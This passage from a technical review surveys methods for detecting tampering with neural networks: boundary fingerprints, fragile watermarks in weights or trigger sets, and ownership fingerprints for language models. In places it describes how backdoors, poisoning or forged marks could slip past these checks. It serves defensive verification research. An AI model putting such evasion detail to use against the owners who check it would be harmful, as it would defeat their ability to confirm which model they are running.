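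$$-\sum_i \left(p_i + \mathbb{E}[\Delta p_i]\right)\log p_i = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which equals $\log K$ when $K$ classes tie. But the change has dropped out of the formula. It gives $\log K$ even for a model that nobody has touched, so it measures how undecided the input is, and not how far tampering moves the answer.

A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that $K$ classes are almost exactly tied and tampering moves their logits at random, by much more than the gaps between them. Each class is then equally likely to have the highest logit, so the label stays the same with probability $1/K$ and changes with probability $1 - 1/K$. The probability of a change is 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 90% for ten.

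Bai and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. For each of six kinds of tampering, they made ten tampered models and ran 100 tests on each, drawing inputs at random from a pool of 1,000. For the subtlest kinds, they fine-tuned the model on a single wrongly labelled image, updating only the last layer in the "targeted" attack and every layer in the "degradation" attack.

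On CIFAR-10, a single query detected the targeted attack in 35.7% of tests with two tied classes and 65.2% with ten. Both rates are below the 50% and 90% that random movement would give, perhaps because such a small change often fails to close even a narrow margin. Bai and colleagues report a ten-class rate 132% higher than PublicCheck's in the same test, which implies about 28% for PublicCheck. The relative advantage was 89% on traffic signs and 47% on ImageNet.

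Sensitive samples did better in one comparison, against the trojan attack. One sensitive sample had a detection rate 3.7 percentage points higher than one two-class IBSF input on CIFAR-10, and 2.1 points higher on traffic signs. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the attack's heavy changes to the last layer, since sensitive samples respond most to changes in that layer's weights. IBSF had the higher detection rate at larger $K$.

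With five queries and a large enough $K$, IBSF detected the tampering in every test, while PublicCheck and sensitive samples sometimes missed the targeted and degradation attacks. This is compatible with the perfect score Wang and colleagues reported for PublicCheck with five inputs, because they tested backdoors and pruning, which change a model more than one mislabelled image does. Differences in the attacks tested also mean that AID's four queries can't be ranked against PublicCheck's five.

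IBSF is also fast. For a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet, it took 3.9 seconds to make one input, compared with 17 seconds for PublicCheck and 141 for the sensitive-sample method. The sensitive-sample method is slow because its objective already contains a derivative with respect to the weights, which must then be differentiated again with respect to the pixels. IBSF's objective depends only on the model's outputs, so it needs only one round of differentiation.

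### Learning from altered copies

The flip distance and the tie argument both rely on assumptions about how tampering moves a boundary. An owner can avoid some of these by making a few altered copies of the reference model and looking for inputs on which the copies disagree with it. He, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models*, build fingerprints from disagreement among nearby models. (The first author is Chaoxiang He, not the He of the sensitive-sample papers.) In its simplest form, such a search maximises the average difference in output over the copies:

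$$\max_x \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D\big(f(W,x),\, f(W_j,x)\big)$$

Here $W_1, \dots, W_n$ are the weights of the altered copies and $D$ is any measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. This form needs no Taylor approximation, since the owner can run the copies and observe their outputs.

In a variant of PublicCheck, Wang and colleagues trained a substitute model and an attacked version of it, then searched for images on which the two disagreed, rather than searching for the reference model's boundary. With one input, this raised the detection rate for backdoors by 22% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by roughly 11% on CIFAR-10. With two or more inputs, the gain was about 1%.

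Inputs made this way may detect the kinds of tampering in the copies better than other kinds, so the choice of copies matters. The software that accompanies He and Bai's paper, CGCL-codes' *BIV Benchmark*, can produce more kinds of tampered model than the six in the IBSF tests. It adds quantisation, distillation (training a new model on the old one's outputs) and unlearning (removing what a model learned from chosen data). An owner could use some kinds to make a fingerprint and test it on the others.

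### Steeper boundaries

Placing an input close to the boundary reduces the numerator of its flip distance. In *SDBF*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) also try to increase the denominator by placing inputs where the boundary is steep and the outputs react strongly to any change. They then spread the inputs over different parts of the boundary.

To avoid the heavy computation of differentiating twice, SDBF uses the size of the logits as a proxy for steepness. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so an input can have large logits and still be tied between classes. The connection with steepness is easiest to see in the last layer. With that layer's weights fixed, large logits generally require large incoming activations $h$, and the gradient of the margin with respect to those weights has norm $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert h \rVert$.

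The following detection rates, in per cent, come from a side-by-side test on ImageNet with one query per check. The test also included MiSentry, another fingerprinting method. The fine-tuning was light, changing only the last layer at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Backdoor | Targeted attack | Unlearning | Quantisation | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | 35.4 | 67.1 | 50.2 | 43.1 | 81.2 | 72.2 |
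| PublicCheck | 42.5 | 82.4 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| MiSentry | 84.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| IBSF, 2 classes | 56.3 | 84.9 | 75.6 | 68.8 | 90.4 | 85.5 |
| IBSF, 10 classes | 88.7 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| SDBF, 2 classes | 62.1 | 88.7 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 90.5 | 89.4 |
| SDBF, 10 classes | 91.4 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.4 |

SDBF with ten classes has the highest rate in every column, and its results are the strongest among the classifier methods described here. Most of the improvement comes from having more classes. For fine-tuning, going from two classes to ten raises IBSF's rate by 32 percentage points, from 56.3% to 88.7%, while switching from IBSF to SDBF at ten classes adds fewer than 3. Those two IBSF rates are close to the 50% and 90% expected from the tie argument.

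A single query doesn't reliably detect even a complete replacement of the model. When the served model had a different architecture, ten-class SDBF inputs missed the change in 3.9% of tests. An unrelated model can still return the expected label by chance.

Some owners train a classifier on adversarial examples to smooth its boundaries, which might leave fewer steep points for a search to find. On two CIFAR-10 models trained this way, SDBF detected changes slightly less well with two tied classes but remained effective with three or more. Its developers tentatively suggest that such training smooths the boundary between pairs of classes and has less effect where three or more meet.

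### The cost of closeness

If almost any weight change can flip an input's label, the label may also flip when nobody has changed the weights. For example, if rounding differences between two machines move the margin by 0.03, an input with a margin of 0.02 can change its label. These methods raise an alarm if any label differs from the expected one, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of flipping on an honest host, a check with five inputs raises a false alarm 4.9% of the time.

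Aramoon, Chen and Qu report zero false positives for *AID*, and Wang and colleagues claim the same for PublicCheck. This is unsurprising on a single machine, because the expected labels come from the reference model itself. A test of numerical noise would run the unchanged model on other hardware or with other software, and Wang and colleagues describe no such experiment. Bai and colleagues tested IBSF only on tampered models and give no false-positive rate. The SDBF figures above are also detection rates on tampered models, so they don't measure false alarms.

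The best available hint is the comparison of 16-bit and 32-bit weights that Docena and colleagues made on tiny networks. Near a two-way tie, the largest difference they found corresponds to a shift of about 0.00016 in the margin, so an input with a margin of 0.02 would have been safe. But a search that rewards closeness alone has no reason to stop at 0.02, and larger networks have more steps at which rounding errors can build up. Language models add random sampling on top of this, which is why Hu and colleagues object that existing methods depend on stable outputs. (Auditors of language models can still make use of near-ties, between possible next tokens.)

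An owner who expects numerical noise can run the reference model on several platforms, record how much the margins change, and discard any input whose margin is smaller than the recorded change. This reduces sensitivity, but extra queries can compensate. In the PublicCheck experiments, the detection rate with one input was less than half as high at the widest noise scale as at the narrowest, but nine inputs still detected all the tampering.

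## Fragile watermarks: marks built to break when weights change

Boundary methods leave the model unchanged and look for inputs for which its top classes are already nearly tied. An owner willing to alter the model can instead add a mark that later modification destroys.

Some of these marks are stored in the weights, so a checker has to read the weights to find them. They suit someone who has downloaded a model or runs it on a device. They are of little use to an API customer, who would have to trust the host to show the right file, just as with a reported hash. Other marks are in the model's behaviour. The owner trains the model to give agreed answers to certain inputs, and the checker sends those inputs as ordinary queries.

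### Writing a hash into the weights

Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, hide a network's own hash in its weights. Their method is reversible, so the checker can extract the hash and restore every weight exactly.

The owner first chooses weights that have little effect on the network's output. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one channel of output, and the owner records how each channel responds to a set of images. A channel whose responses have low entropy responds similarly to every image, so the owner writes the mark into the weights of the filters that produce such channels.

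The next step turns those weights into whole numbers. In the experiments, Guan and colleagues took the second and third significant digits of each weight, kept the sign, and added 128 to make the result positive. Call this number $v$. The owner counts how often each value occurs and notes the most common one, $v_{\text{peak}}$, and a higher value that no weight has, $v_{\text{gap}}$. Each weight at the peak can carry one bit $b$:

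$$v' = \begin{cases} v + b & \text{if } v = v_{\text{peak}} \\ v + 1 & \text{if } v_{\text{peak}} < v < v_{\text{gap}} \\ v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second line adds one to the values just above the peak. This empties the slot next to the peak, so any weight found there after embedding must be one that was originally at the peak and now carries a 1.

The following example uses six invented weights, with the peak at 160 and the gap at 162.

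| Original weight | Digits | $v$ | Bit carried | $v'$ | Marked weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01326 | 32 | 160 | 1 | 161 | 0.01336 |
| 0.02324 | 32 | 160 | 0 | 160 | 0.02324 |
| 0.04351 | 35 | 163 | none | 163 | 0.04351 |
| −0.01207 | −20 | 108 | none | 108 | −0.01207 |
| 0.07328 | 32 | 160 | 1 | 161 | 0.07338 |
| 0.05338 | 33 | 161 | none | 162 | 0.05348 |

The bits 101 are a toy checksum of the original weights. The weights' significant digits add up to 85, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, and 5 is 101 in binary. Guan and colleagues instead use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash.

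A checker who knows the peak and the gap reads 161, 160 and 161 as the bits 1, 0 and 1, and skips the other weights. The checker then subtracts 1 from every value above 160 and up to 162, which restores the six original weights. Their checksum is 101, which matches the mark.

If an attacker raises the third marked weight to 0.04371, the checker still extracts 101, but the digits of the restored weights now add up to 87. This gives a checksum of 111, so the check fails. If the attacker instead changes the first marked weight from 0.01336 to 0.01326, the restored weights are all correct, but the extracted mark is 001 and the check fails again. A three-bit checksum would miss about one random change in eight. With SHA-256, the chance of missing a change is negligible.

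Guan and colleagues marked five image classifiers and restored all of them without error. They measured top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five most probable. Marking a single layer lowered it by at most 0.3 percentage points. The largest drop, from 76.8% to 76.2%, came from marking three layers of MobileNet, a small network. This slightly exceeds the 0.5-point limit claimed in the paper's abstract. Users can avoid the loss by restoring the original weights before running the model, but the restored copy has no mark.

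### What embedding adds to an ordinary hash

An owner could instead publish the SHA-256 value. The reversible scheme also ends by comparing hashes, so it can't detect any change that a published hash would miss. One advantage of embedding is that the mark is stored in the model file itself. MPAI, a standards body, describes a use case in which an owner distributes a watermarked network to customers and can later check whether it has changed. But a signature file stored next to the weights does nearly the same job without changing them.

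Anyone who can rewrite the weights may also be able to rewrite a mark embedded in them. An attacker could extract the hash, restore the original weights, add a backdoor, and embed the hash of the new model. Guan and colleagues base their security argument on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 value, which does not prevent this attack. They encrypt the embedded bits, so the attacker would need the key. But if checkers use the same secret key, each could forge a mark. The owner could avoid this by embedding a public-key signature of the hash, which anyone can verify but only the owner can produce. A common type of signature would fit, since it takes 512 bits and the shortest mark in the experiments had 5,530.

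Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, object that a hash must be calculated differently for each software framework and can neither locate nor repair damage. The first problem is minor, because the owner can specify an order in which to hash the weight values themselves. The owner can also locate damage by publishing a separate hash for each layer or block of weights. This becomes impractical for single weights, because a 256-bit hash takes eight times the storage of a 32-bit weight.

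Repair is the better argument for embedding a watermark, because restoring changed weights requires redundant information about them. A backup copy is the simplest source, but a device with little storage and no network connection may not have one. A scheme that hides the redundant information in the weights themselves takes no extra space.

A mark read from the weights can also raise an alarm over a harmless edit. *Find the Lady* (2024) explains that neurons within a layer can be reordered with little or no effect on the output. A mark that depends on the order of the weights would break, even though the network computes the same function. That alarm is useful to an owner who wants exactly the approved file, since a query-based check cannot detect such a change.

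### Marks for single layers and blocks

If the owner embeds a separate mark in each part of the model, the marks can help locate damage. *DeepiSign* (2021) describes a method that embeds a secret and its hash in an image classifier. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, the method works layer by layer, using a wavelet transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into coarse and fine components. Because the hash covers the secret rather than the weights, the method can detect only tampering that disturbs the components carrying the secret, whereas a hash of the whole model covers every weight.

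*NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) is designed for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars and surveillance. The owner divides the weights into blocks and applies a secret linear transformation to each. A genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidates, then adjusts the last bits of the weights so that each block carries its part of the mark. If the mark is broken, the owner can tell which block was damaged.

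Later papers disagree about whether NeuNAC reduces a model's performance. Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, list it as having no effect on accuracy, while Gao and colleagues say that it lowers performance and misses some tampering. Zhaoxia Yin is an author of both papers. Any short mark can be expected to miss some tampering. If a block carries $k$ bits and tampering scrambles them at random, they all still match the mark with probability $2^{-k}$.

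### Locating and repairing a single weight

Gao and colleagues compare their method with that of Zhao and colleagues (2022), which overwrites the last 12 bits of each weight with information about other weights. This makes it possible to find which block of weights was changed and partly repair it. Gao and colleagues' method goes further by storing in each weight a check on that weight and a backup of its neighbour.

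Their networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number with one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 fraction bits that give its digits. The method reassigns these bits as follows.

| Bits, from the front | Content |
|---|---|
| 11 | The original sign, exponent and first two fraction bits |
| 1 | An adaptive bit, used to win back accuracy |
| 11 | A mutual check, computed from this weight, the previous one and a secret key |
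| 9 | A self-check, computed from the 23 bits before it |

(The paper's text gives the mutual check eight bits in one place, but its totals and its error estimate require eleven.)

The owner shuffles each layer's weights with the secret key and arranges them in a circle. Each weight's mutual check is the XOR of its own leading bits and those of the weight before it. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Applying XOR to the check and one weight's leading bits recovers the other's, so the check also serves as a backup.

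With four bits in place of eleven, suppose weight A starts with 1011, the next weight B starts with 0110, and the key is 1100. B's mutual check is

$$1011 \oplus 0110 \oplus 1100 = 0001$$

If someone overwrites A, its self-check no longer fits. The checker then takes B's mutual check, removes B's own bits and the key, and gets A's leading bits back:

$$0001 \oplus 0110 \oplus 1100 = 1011$$

A random change to a weight passes all 20 check bits with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Repair requires the self-check, because a failed mutual check alone does not show whether A or B is damaged. Gao and colleagues suggest computing the self-check as the remainder when the preceding 23 bits are divided by 512, or with another hash function. Taken literally, that remainder is the last nine of the 23 bits. Flipping the weight's sign would not change them, so the self-check needs a proper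 hash function.

Repair fails if the next weight is damaged too. When an attacker overwrites a random 20% of the weights, about 80% of those have an intact neighbour, so 4% of all weights stay damaged. If the attacker overwrites 50%, 25% stay damaged. Gao and colleagues tested this by overwriting random weights in the first layer of four networks with random values. They report good recovery with up to about 20% of the weights overwritten. LeNet, the smallest network, declined steadily and collapsed only at about 90%.

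### The price in accuracy

The check bits overwrite bits that the model was using. Replacing the last 12 bits of a weight changes it by less than 0.05%, while replacing the last 20 can change it by up to 12.5%. Gao and colleagues measured the effect on the accuracy (in per cent) of four networks.

| Network | Unmarked | 12 bits replaced (Zhao) | 20 bits replaced | 20 bits, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
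| LeNet | 97.65 | 97.65 | 97.54 | 97.82 |
| AlexNet | 97.49 | 97.49 | 97.63 | 98.63 |
| ResNet18 | 71.89 | 71.88 | 64.16 | 72.06 |
| ResNet50 | 73.93 | 73.62 | 58.27 | 74.01 |

The loss was greatest in the deepest network, which Gao and colleagues attribute to small errors that grow from layer to layer.

The correction in the last column uses the adaptive bit. For some of the weights, the owner sets this bit according to whether a larger or smaller value would reduce the training loss. This is in effect a crude round of training in which each weight has two possible values. The owner keeps a layer's new bits only if accuracy on the test images improves. The small gains over the unmarked networks are probably overstated, because the owner used the test images to choose the bits.

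### Training a model to hold fragile answers

To add a behavioural mark, the owner chooses labels for a set of trigger images and trains the model to give those labels, much as an attacker would install a backdoor. Ownership watermarks use the same technique, but their labels are meant to survive fine-tuning. *Fragile Neural Network Watermarking with Trigger Image Set* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2021) adds a second stage of training that makes the labels easy to lose when the weights change.

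The owner generates the triggers from a secret key and spreads their labels evenly over the classes. In the first stage, the model trains on the triggers and on a tenth of the original training images, using the usual cross-entropy loss. For a trigger with label $y$, this loss is $-\ln p_y$, which falls as the model becomes more confident. The second stage uses only the triggers and adds a penalty:

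$$L = -\ln p_y + \alpha \,\mathrm{Var}(p_1, \dots, p_C)$$

The variance of the $C$ class probabilities is zero when all classes are equally likely and largest when one class has all the probability. The penalty therefore pushes the trigger's class probabilities closer together, while the first term keeps the right label most probable. The owner alternates between the stages until the network gives every trigger its label and accuracy on normal images is acceptable.

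A short calculation shows how the weight $\alpha$ controls fragility. Suppose that the chosen label has probability $p$ and the other classes share the rest equally. The variance is then $(p - 1/C)^2/(C-1)$, and the loss is lowest where

$$p\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right) = \frac{C-1}{2\alpha}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 200$, this gives $p \approx 0.21$ for the label and about 0.09 for each other class, so the label leads only narrowly. If $\alpha$ is below 5, the solution exceeds 1, so the loss is lowest when the model is fully confident, and the penalty is too weak to make the label fragile.

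Zhu and colleagues marked ResNet classifiers and fine-tuned them on five sets of images: the original training set, new images from the same source, and three poisoned sets. For CIFAR-10, they added only 75 bad images to each poisoned set, 0.15% of the size of the training set. The marked models quickly stopped giving the triggers their assigned labels, especially when fine-tuned on poisoned data. Models that had gone through only the first stage retained these labels much better.

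They also counted how many triggers ended up in each class. The counts started out even and became far more uneven after fine-tuning on poisoned data than on clean data. The unevenness could therefore roughly indicate how harmful a change was, though five training sets are too few to establish a reliable threshold.

Estimates of the accuracy loss also differ here. Zhu and colleagues report a loss of less than 0.3 percentage points. In a paper that shares two authors with that one, Yin and colleagues applied the method to ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and measured a drop from 91.2% to 90.3%. The owner decides what accuracy is acceptable before training stops, which may explain some of the difference.

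### "Watermarks" that leave the weights alone

Yin and colleagues use the same loss to train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, until the classifier gives each image its assigned label by a narrow margin. Because the classifier itself is unchanged, this is a fragile fingerprint in the terms used here, although the paper's title calls it a watermark.

Their results agree with the calculation above. They generated 100 triggers for a ten-class ResNet18, fine-tuned its last layer for 60 epochs (passes through the training data), and recorded the average share of triggers that kept their labels.

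| Weight $\alpha$ | Label's probability at the lowest loss (calculated) | Average share of labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 56% |
| 200 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 400 | 0.17 | 34% |
| 800 | 0.14 | 26% |

The real triggers did not give all ten classes equal probability. Yin and colleagues show one, made with $\alpha = 200$, in which the label had a probability of 0.245 and five other classes had about 0.147 each.

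The formula also shows that more classes require a larger $\alpha$. With 100 classes, $\alpha = 200$ would leave the label's probability at 0.50, well above that of any other class. Yin and colleagues used $\alpha = 4{,}000$ for their 100-class model, for which the formula gives 0.12. At one point during fine-tuning, 97% of the triggers still had the right labels. Checking all 100 triggers would have revealed the change, but checking one at random would have missed it 97% of the time.

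According to Yin and colleagues, making the triggers requires only queries to the classifier. But training a generator usually requires derivatives computed through the classifier, which queries don't return, and the paper doesn't explain how to train one without them. An owner can compute the derivatives from the weights, but an outsider may not be able to use the method.

*Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* also describes a fingerprint, made of pairs of inputs on either side of a decision boundary. Near-ties between the outputs are harder to find as the number of classes grows, so the method adds a small layer that reduces the model's $N$ outputs to two. The layer's weights come from each user's own key, so inputs made for one user do not work for another. The search first adjusts an image to bring the two outputs together and make the logits large, which tends to find places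 where the boundary moves easily. It then changes the image in tiny steps until it crosses the boundary, and saves the versions from just before and just after the crossing.

The next table gives detection rates, in per cent, for a backdoor trained into the network with ten marked images. The researchers took the edge-points from AID, the earlier boundary method, and paired them at random.

| Data set | One ordinary image | Two edge-points | One matched pair |
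|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.9 | 85.4 | 99.6 |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 0.0 | 74.9 | 92.6 |
| Flowers (102 classes) | 3.2 | 48.5 | 99.2 |

Matched pairs did not always perform best. When the researchers fine-tuned the traffic-sign model at a learning rate of $10^{-8}$, which makes each training step tiny, a matched pair detected the change in 51.4% of tests, while two edge-points detected it in 75.6%. For 8-bit quantisation, they found no significant advantage for matched pairs over random pairs.

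The extra layer takes all $N$ outputs of the served model as its input, so a checker who receives only the top label can't run the check.

### A separate mark for each customer

*DeepAuth* (Lao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) alters the model slightly for each user, so that each version has its own pattern of answers to a set of key samples. A trusted server stores the pattern for each version, so a check can confirm both that the model is intact and whose copy it is. The attacker may have full access to the marked model but must not know the key samples.

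A good key sample lies close to the boundary, so that a small amount of retraining can change its label, and far from normal images, so that this retraining does little harm. Lao and colleagues start from adversarial examples that took a large change to produce. They then measure how unusual each one looks inside the network. If $h(x)$ is the list of signals in a chosen layer, the score is

$$\sqrt{h(x)^{\top} A^{-1} h(x)}, \qquad A = \mu I + \sum_{u} h(u)\,h(u)^{\top}$$

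where $u$ runs over a set of normal images, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The score is high if $x$ produces signals that normal images rarely produce. Lao and colleagues keep the samples with the highest scores and adjust them until the two leading logits differ by less than 0.0005.

The embedding step is designed to keep the key samples fragile. The search that produces an adversarial example moves an image in small steps until its label flips. Let $x_t$ be a key sample just past the flip, and let $x_{t-1}$ and $x_{t+1}$ be the versions one step earlier and one step later. The owner retrains the model to give $x_t$ the same label as $x_{t-1}$, while $x_{t+1}$ keeps the other label. This moves the boundary from just before $x_t$ to just after it, so $x_t$ has a new label but is still close to the boundary.

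Lao and colleagues embedded 1,024 different signatures for each training setting, with success rates of 100% on handwritten digits and at least 99.8% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy hardly changed, but some individual predictions did. In one CIFAR-10 setting, about 2% of predictions changed: 0.79% went from right to wrong, 0.79% from wrong to right, and 0.50% from one wrong answer to another. Measuring only accuracy would have missed these changes because the gains and losses were equal.

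### Networks that return images

A classifier's answer is a single label, but some networks take an image and return another, for example with the noise removed. The mark can then be a picture. Robinette, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks*, trained networks to reproduce normal images but to return a plain green image whenever the input had a small purple patch in its top left corner. The loss adds the errors on the two tasks:

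$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(w, \hat{x}_w)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two images, $\hat{x}$ is the output for a normal image $x$, $w$ is the green image, and $\hat{x}_w$ is the output for an image with the patch.

Robinette and colleagues tested seven networks on three sets of images. They measured the mark by the correlation between the output and the green image, with 0.95 as the threshold for passing. Before any change, the correlation was at least 0.998 in all 21 cases. They then fine-tuned each network for one or five epochs, or trained a different trigger into it. The mark failed every time, and the correlation was never above 0.55. Two ownership watermarks that they tested for comparison survived all of these changes.

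The loss has no term like Zhu and colleagues' variance penalty, which places the mark near a tipping point. The mark probably breaks because the network forgets the green image once training no longer includes it. If so, the experiments show that the mark breaks under a full epoch of retraining, but they give little evidence about smaller edits. The mark's fragility also depends on the chosen response. When the response was a coloured patch instead of a whole green image, two of the networks still had a correlation of about 0.87 after one epoch, not far below the threshold for passing.

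The test for image quality was lenient. A marked network passed if its error was within 0.02 of the unmarked network's, but no unmarked network had an error above about 0.01. One network's error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0006 and it still passed.

### Obstacles for language models

All of these experiments used image networks, and neither type of mark transfers easily to a language model. Developers often distribute language models in the 16-bit format bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Gao and colleagues' scheme doesn't fit because it puts 20 check bits into every weight. A reversible mark needs less room, but changing a weight's third significant digit is about the smallest adjustment the format can represent. The owner would have to apply the shift to the stored bits instead of to decimal digits.

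The obstacle for a behavioural mark is that the extra training can change the model's other answers. If 2% of an image classifier's answers change, 2% of its users' queries are affected. A language model's answer contains many tokens, each of which depends on those before it. If a mark changed the top-ranked token at 2% of positions, independently of one another, the probability that a 100-token answer would stay the same would be only $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. An owner would therefore have to evaluate the marked model almost as if it were new.

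## Robust fingerprints, and why they answer a different question

Researchers have nevertheless trained secret answers into language models, mostly to prove ownership. A developer whose weights have leaked may suspect that the model behind an API is a copy. An ownership check tests whether that model derives from the developer's own. Sensitive samples and fragile watermarks instead provide an integrity check, which tests whether the served model is exactly the reference model.

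Ownership checks and integrity checks are easy to confuse because both compare a model's answers to prepared inputs with a stored list. But a fine-tuned copy of the reference model should pass an ownership check and fail an integrity check. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) makes the same distinction between fragile marks and robust ones, which survive routine processing. Most of the applications it covers need a robust mark.

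Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, state the goals of an ownership check formally, which makes the difference easy to see. Let $D(\theta)$ be the set of models that someone could make from the reference model by fine-tuning, pruning, quantising or similar processing. An ideal check returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

$$V_{\text{own}}(\theta') = 1 \iff \theta' = \theta \ \text{ or } \ \theta' \in D(\theta), \qquad V_{\text{int}}(\theta') = 1 \iff \theta' = \theta$$

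The ideal checks give opposite results for every model in $D(\theta)$ and for no other model. Every kind of tampering described so far, except outright replacement, produces a model in $D(\theta)$.

| | Ownership check | Integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers wanted from a fine-tuned, pruned or quantised copy | Same as the reference model's | Different |
| Answers wanted from an unrelated model | Different | Different |
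| A miss | A derived model no longer gives the expected answers | A changed model still gives the expected answers |
| A false alarm | An unrelated model gives the expected answers by chance | The unchanged model gives a different answer |

### Inputs a little way from the boundary

Like the boundary methods described earlier, IPGuard stores the labels that the owner's model gives to inputs near its decision boundary. If a suspect model gives the same labels for most of these inputs, the owner treats it as a likely copy.

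Robust and fragile fingerprints use inputs at different distances from the decision boundary. Cao and colleagues avoid points on the boundary, because processing the model can easily change their labels, and points far from it, because unrelated models would give those the same labels. In the earlier example of flip distances, an integrity checker would choose input A, whose label flips after a weight change of length 0.005. An ownership checker would choose something more like input C, which needs a change of 0.5.

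Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard on three image datasets, using copies of classifiers altered by two kinds each of fine-tuning, retraining and compression. They report that it identified the altered copies and did not flag dozens of other classifiers as copies.

Another early approach used adversarial examples that transfer, meaning that they fool more than one model. An example that fools every model cannot help identify a model's owner, so *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) looks for examples that transfer to models derived from the owner's but not to models trained independently.

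### Secret answers in language models

For language models, the owner usually fine-tunes the model to give chosen responses to secret prompts. Papers in this area call the result a fingerprint, even though the fine-tuning alters the weights, and often reserve "watermark" for a signal in the generated text.

In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) begin with ten questions and 256 possible responses. The owner feeds each question, along with the full sets of questions and responses, into a cryptographic hash function, and the last byte of the hash determines the response to that question. This prevents a false claimant from querying someone else's model and presenting its answers as a fingerprint, because the hash would almost certainly give different answers.

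The owner then trains the model on the ten pairs, with a penalty for changing its output on other prompts. The training data also surrounds the questions with random tokens and varied system prompts, the standing instructions a host places before a user's message. Without the varied prompts, the model stopped giving the fingerprint answers when it received an instruction such as "answer like a pirate". With them, it gave the right answer more than 99% of the time for questions made of random tokens, and 82.8% of the time on average for questions in ordinary English.

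Two correct answers out of ten are enough to establish ownership. Russinovich and colleagues take the chance of an accidental match on one question to be one in a thousand. An unrelated model would then pass with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{10} - 10 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{9} \approx 0.000045$$

The low threshold lets the fingerprint survive considerable damage. Storing the weights in 8 bits reduced the probability of the expected answers by less than 2.5% in every model tested. After Llama-3-8B models were fine-tuned for three epochs on general instructions, medical conversations or both, an owner could usually still get two correct answers within a few queries, though one combination of fine-tuning and system prompt took 270. A host that paraphrased every output left only two of the ten answers recognisable, the minimum for a claim.

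In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) embed thousands of answers instead of ten. They want a large supply because once an owner reveals an answer in a dispute, other hosts can filter it out.

Unlikely responses to natural prompts damage a model most, because training has to change its behaviour more. Nasery and colleagues therefore choose responses that are uncommon but sensible. The owner ranks the possible next tokens by probability, sets aside the top ones that together account for 80%, and picks the response at random from the next three. On average, the original model gave these responses a probability of 0.014.

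They embedded 24,576 such pairs in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss on a set of standard benchmarks. To test whether the pairs persisted, they fine-tuned marked models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, and counted how often the secret response was still the most probable token. This was true for 77% of the pairs in a model with 1,024 of them, and for over 60% in a model with 8,192.

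An owner with that many pairs can afford to lose a lot of them. Suppose there are $M$ pairs, each response comes from $k$ candidates, and the owner claims a model if more than $m$ responses match. Nasery and colleagues show that the probability of a false claim is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

With $M = 1{,}024$, $k = 3$ and $m = 512$, this is about $2 \times 10^{-25}$, so the owner could lose almost half the answers and still make a safe claim.

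The 77% figure comes from training that keeps the model close to the original. Without that restriction, 97.1% of the pairs survived, but the benchmark score fell from 61.1 to 58.0. Nasery and colleagues suggest that adding more pairs leaves more of them close to being forgotten. Designers of fragile trigger sets aim for this sensitivity to change, which is a defect in an ownership fingerprint.

### When the thief controls the answers

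A thief who runs the stolen model can edit its output. To prove a claim in court, the owner has to disclose at least one prompt and its answer. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that the thief passes this pair to an accomplice, who trains a second stolen copy to forget it.

Their defence keeps part of the fingerprint outside the model. A registration authority draws a secret key and uses it to set the weights of a small encoder, a network that turns a sentence into what looks like nonsense. The owner trains the language model to turn the encoder's output back into the original sentence, with an error-correcting code added. To check a suspect API, a judge encodes a sentence, sends the output to the API as a prompt, corrects errors in the answer and measures how closely the corrected answer matches the original sentence.

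Xiong and colleagues report that their fingerprint had a 100% success rate on 12 models after attempts to unlearn it or to disguise the answers by deleting words, paraphrasing or making other edits. Prompts made with a wrong key never triggered the fingerprint. After ordinary fine-tuning, it persisted about as well as the fingerprint from an earlier method.

The paper describes the performance loss as minimal, but that is hard to reconcile with Mistral 7B's drop from 64% to 55% on a set of language-understanding tests. The other three models in that comparison lost between one and three percentage points.

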